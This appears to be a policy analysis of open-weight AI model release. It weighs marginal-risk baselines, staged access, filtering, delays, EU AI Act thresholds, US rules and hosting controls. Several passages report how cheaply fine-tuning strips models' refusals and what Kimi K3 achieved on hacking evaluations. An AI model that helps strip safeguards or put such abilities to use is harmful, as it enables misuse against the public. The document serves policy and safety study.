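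If removing refusals becomes cheaper for every model at once, a new model's lead over its rivals doesn't change, so comparing it with them gives the same result as before. The overall danger still rises because more people can afford to alter any of the models. A new model can also add risk without outscoring its rivals if it is cheaper to alter or run.

Under this rule, small increases can add up because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten models come out in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each developer calls 3 points immaterial. The last model is 30 points above the original baseline, though nobody decided that a 30-point rise was acceptable. Small tests make this more likely. One of OpenAI's biology tests had a margin of error of about 14 points, so a 3-point rise could easily go undetected.

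Withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available to download. This marginal-risk argument justifies releasing models at or below the baseline, but not a series of models that are each slightly above it. To limit this gradual increase in risk, a developer can also compare its model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of two years ago, or set an absolute level of ability above which it will not publish. Either limit works better if several developers or a regulator adopt it, because a limit that only one developer observes would mostly send users to its rivals.

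The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model, but access to closed models can be withdrawn. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. No government could withdraw weights that people had already downloaded, so an open model that only matches a closed one makes permanent an ability that someone could previously have taken away.

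### Research, competition and defence

Supporters of open release first cite its value for research. According to Thinking Machines, we know how shallow refusals are only because researchers could study open weights directly. Developers could instead give vetted researchers private access to a model's internals, but then the developers would choose who tests their claims. Outsiders found the weaknesses in RepNoise and TAR by downloading the defended models.

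On competition, Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model themselves, so they will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. If the United States shut down its open-weight development, those users would move to Chinese models, and Chinese progress would probably not slow.

This is a good argument against a ban, but it does not show that open models should be exempt from safety requirements. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. The developer of an open model would have to show that the risk is acceptable without the model's refusals.

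Open models can also help defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for a mix of open and proprietary models so defensive tools can spread widely. Thinking Machines cites the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, after fine-tuning a model to find and fix software flaws.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that attackers can use the same skill. Cheap fine-tuning helps both sides, but an attacker needs only one unpatched system, while defenders have to write a fix and get it installed everywhere. Defenders therefore benefit most if they get the model before attackers do.

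### Widening access in stages

A staged release gives defenders that head start. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed models.

Thinking Machines proposes starting with a limited group who can use the model but not alter it, then opening monitored access to the public. Vetted defenders would be able to fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers would be able to study its internals. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supports release. Until then, it could monitor how people use the model and revoke their access.

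The developer can revoke access no matter what fine-tuning costs. When fine-tuning is cheap, the developer also learns more from the fine-tuning stage, because many outsiders can try changes it did not think of. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this stage as a rehearsal will usually not want to block harmful training data, since it wants to see realistic misuse. Allowing that data seems safe only if the altered models stay on the developer's servers and few people can use them.

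Each stage also gives access to more people who might misuse the model. Thinking Machines acknowledges this but replies that defenders cannot prepare without access to capable models. A stronger objection is that a short stage may be a formality. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Thinking Machines planned about one week for Inkling 2 Small. A week or two is long enough to find a serious fault, but not for every hospital to patch its software. Thinking Machines says its stages need not end in publication, but outsiders can't check this until it publishes the conditions that would make it stop.

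Casper and colleagues describe some technical options between hosted access and open weights. A developer could run part of the model on the user's device and keep the remaining layers on its own server. This slows the model down because the two parts have to communicate for every token. Researchers also do not yet know how easily an attacker could rebuild the missing layers of a large model. Encrypting the model is even less practical because current methods handle tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

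### Publishing a smaller or filtered model

A smaller model usually knows less and reasons less well, and cheaper fine-tuning does not remove that limit. However, smaller models are easier to alter and run, so a developer that publishes one instead of a large model lets more people use and modify a less capable system. Withholding the large model also restricts access to its level of ability only briefly, because models that fit on a consumer graphics card have trailed the frontier by about a year or less.

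Filtering training data is useful if the missing knowledge would be hard to restore and no comparable unfiltered model is available. Cheaper GPUs affect only the first condition, and only partly, because an attacker still has to find the right documents. Developers should therefore filter out subjects for which good training text is scarce, but not rely on filtering for subjects that any large collection of web pages covers well.

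Once a rival publishes a comparable unfiltered model, the filtered release adds little risk, even if someone restores everything the filtering removed. The developer would have paid for a safeguard that protects the public only until the rival's model is published.

### Waiting

If refusals are a model's only safeguard, delaying publication by six months delays the unrestricted version by about six months, because someone usually removes the refusals within weeks. The falling cost of removal makes almost no difference to this.

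The result is different for a durable safeguard. Suppose attackers cannot afford to remove it until early 2030, when compute becomes cheap enough. Publishing the model a year later does not change that date, so the safeguard protects the public for one year less after release. The delay helps only to the extent that attackers need time to study the particular model, which they cannot do without the weights.

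Delaying a release also helps less once a rival publishes a comparable model. The leading Chinese and American open-weight models are about three months apart, so a longer delay by one developer may achieve little unless defenders use the time. Defenders did use the roughly four months between Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview and the launch of GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today may become safer to publish later as defences improve.

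### Keeping the weights private

A company that keeps its weights private keeps control of its model no matter how cheap fine-tuning becomes, though it still has to monitor any fine-tuning service it sells. But as open models become cheaper to adapt, customers have less reason to accept the company's restrictions.

Tech Against Terrorism, the organization behind the terrorism benchmark described earlier, argues that anyone publishing a frontier model's weights should first try to remove its safeguards and report the result. If the attempt succeeds and the model is highly capable, the right response may be a controlled release or no release. The organization supports open models in general and wants developers to put more effort into refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model.

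TamperBench found at least one effective attack on each of the 21 models it tested, so a simple pass mark would block either every release or none. The proposal is more useful if developers report how much it costs to remove the safeguards and what the altered model can do. Developers can easily afford to measure this, since Anthropic spent only about $4,400 removing GLM-5.3's refusals. Tech Against Terrorism said in July that it knew of no major release with such a test. OpenAI's gpt-oss study comes close, but it concentrated on what the model could do without refusals rather than how hard they were to remove.

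### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The British and American government testing institutes released a joint assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. K3 is a good case for comparing these approaches because much of the evidence on its hacking ability was public before the release became irreversible.

K3 scored 32% in UK AISI / CAISI's run of ExploitBench, the browser test on which it never took full control of the program. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%.

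A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into the simulated company network. The two best closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while K3 completed it in one of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test showed that K3 could complete the attack but not how reliably. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made it easier to break into than a well-protected company's network.

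How much marginal risk K3 added depends on the baseline. It added no new ability beyond the best closed models, but it clearly raised the level of ability that anyone could download and keep, compared with GLM-5.2. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more relevant to an irreversible release, and it supported more testing, or at least giving defenders more time than the eleven days between launch and publication.

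Removing K3's refusals would have made little difference to these results, because it had attempted the exploits anyway. The institutes reported no test of the bigger unknown, which was how much further training could improve K3. Three months later, Moonshot's own post-training had more than doubled K3's score on the company's exploit test. An outsider probably could not have matched that work, but it shows that K3's July scores were far below the limit of what its weights could support.

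K3 also illustrates the ratchet. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking in June, K3 surpassed it in July, and GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits by August. Each developer could describe its model as one step beyond something already available.

### European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market is the model's provider, even if the company is based outside the EU. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market, and the provider is the developer who uploads them, not the repository's host.

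Someone who modifies the model can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission suggests, as a rough test, checking whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

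By the 6ND formula, someone who retrains every weight of a model would reach the threshold by using a third as many tokens as the original developer did. With LoRA, which takes 4ND operations, they would need half as many tokens as the developer used. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. At the October price of $2.74 per H100-hour, that much compute would cost about $6.3 million and $63,000, respectively.

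The table compares four changes with the threshold. It uses the developers' published training totals of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 2 trillion for Llama 2. The GLM-5.3 row treats all 2,200 GPU-hours as H100 training time, which overstates the compute, and assumes the model counts as having systemic risk. If the model did not, the share would be at most 10%.

| Change | Operations | One-third threshold | Share of threshold |
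|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals, Llama 3 8B | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.00003% |
| Adapting Qwen3-8B to Tajik | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.01% |
| Removing refusals, GLM-5.3 | Up to 3.2 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Up to 0.1% |
| Adapting Llama 2 70B to Japanese | 4.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15% |

Even the $80,000 Japanese adaptation falls well short of the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is set high to exempt most people who fine-tune models. Those who do cross it have to document only their own changes.

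Compute is a poor guide to danger, however, because removing refusals changes a model's risk with almost no training. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because the Tajik adaptation used more than 1,000 times as much compute as removing refusals from a model of the same size. A threshold low enough to cover refusal removal would also cover nearly every language project. A rule aimed at models with their refusals removed would have to be based on what those models do. The guidelines partly allow for this, because the one-third test is only indicative and the underlying standard mentions systemic risk.

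For now, most of the responsibility stays with the original developer. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can designate other models. A very large mixture-of-experts model can still fall below this threshold. A model with Inkling's 41 billion active parameters would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach it.

Open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Protection against theft matters only until the weights are public. Since the guidelines came out, the Commission has said it will enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

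A developer cannot use its safeguards to keep a model out of the systemic-risk category, though it can count them towards its duty to reduce risk. This fits the evidence on how easily people remove safeguards. The category covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time, so a given level of ability can drop out of it as the frontier advances. This builds something like the marginal-risk ratchet into the law.

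Developers outside the EU can also avoid being the provider by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. A European business adopting such a model should check the model's licence, because the business could take on duties it has no practical way to meet.

### American rules

The United States relies on voluntary testing. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to measure models' hacking ability with a classified benchmark. Developers of the most capable models can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not mention open weights or authorize any mandatory licence for publishing a model.

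In August the administration completed the framework for this testing but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua reports that open models could still face review later if their abilities increase sharply. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework was still secret in mid-October and its coverage unclear.

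The exemption makes sense if open models always trail the closed ones that the government has already tested. But it exempts the only models that nobody can withdraw if releasing them turns out to be a mistake. In practice, closed models face much more government pressure. After the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials approved. The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system and wants Congress to set public rules, with court review, for restrictions on any model, including open ones.

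Congress has concentrated on Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. A House bill, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba.

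The Senate bill also covers models substantially derived from the banned ones by fine-tuning, merging or compression. Unlike the European test, it applies regardless of how much compute the modification used, so a $50 adaptation of a Qwen model could fall under it. Neither proposal would stop private American companies or individuals from downloading Chinese weights.

Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations wrote to oppose broad restrictions on open models. Any such measure has limited reach once weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints.

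### What hosts and inference providers can do

Many users get access to a published model through a repository such as Hugging Face, which distributes the files, or an inference provider, which runs the model on its own hardware for customers.

A repository can remove modified models, restrict who downloads them, or label them clearly. Hugging Face already bans models made for cyberattacks, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to find every violation among so many uploads. An automatic refusal test would help. Testing one model on 200 harmful requests, with answers of 500 tokens each, would generate 100,000 tokens and cost about 10 cents at a dollar per million tokens. Loading thousands of different models would add to the cost, and someone would still have to decide what to do with a model stripped of its safeguards that a safety researcher uploaded for study.

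Repositories could also check where a model came from. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights alone, which could show that a renamed upload is a modified copy of a known model. Enforcing a rule like the Senate's on derived models would also require such methods.

Inference providers have more control because the model runs on their machines. They can add filters, check customers' identities and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market argues that companies providing access are often best placed to act. Tech Against Terrorism wants them to investigate customers who run stripped models at scale. A company that only rents out GPUs has less control, since it would have to inspect private workloads to know which models its customers run.

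These controls matter most for the largest models. Few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves, so most who want to use it will go through a provider. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a home computer without a provider. As smaller models gain abilities that once required larger ones, providers will lose this control over those abilities.

Lawfare also describes a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability based on a model's nationality would miss American models whose safeguards have been removed, and it would burden companies that host Chinese models responsibly. Duties based on what the hosted model does and whether the provider checks its customers would match the risk more closely. Neither approach would cover a model without safeguards hosted in a permissive country.
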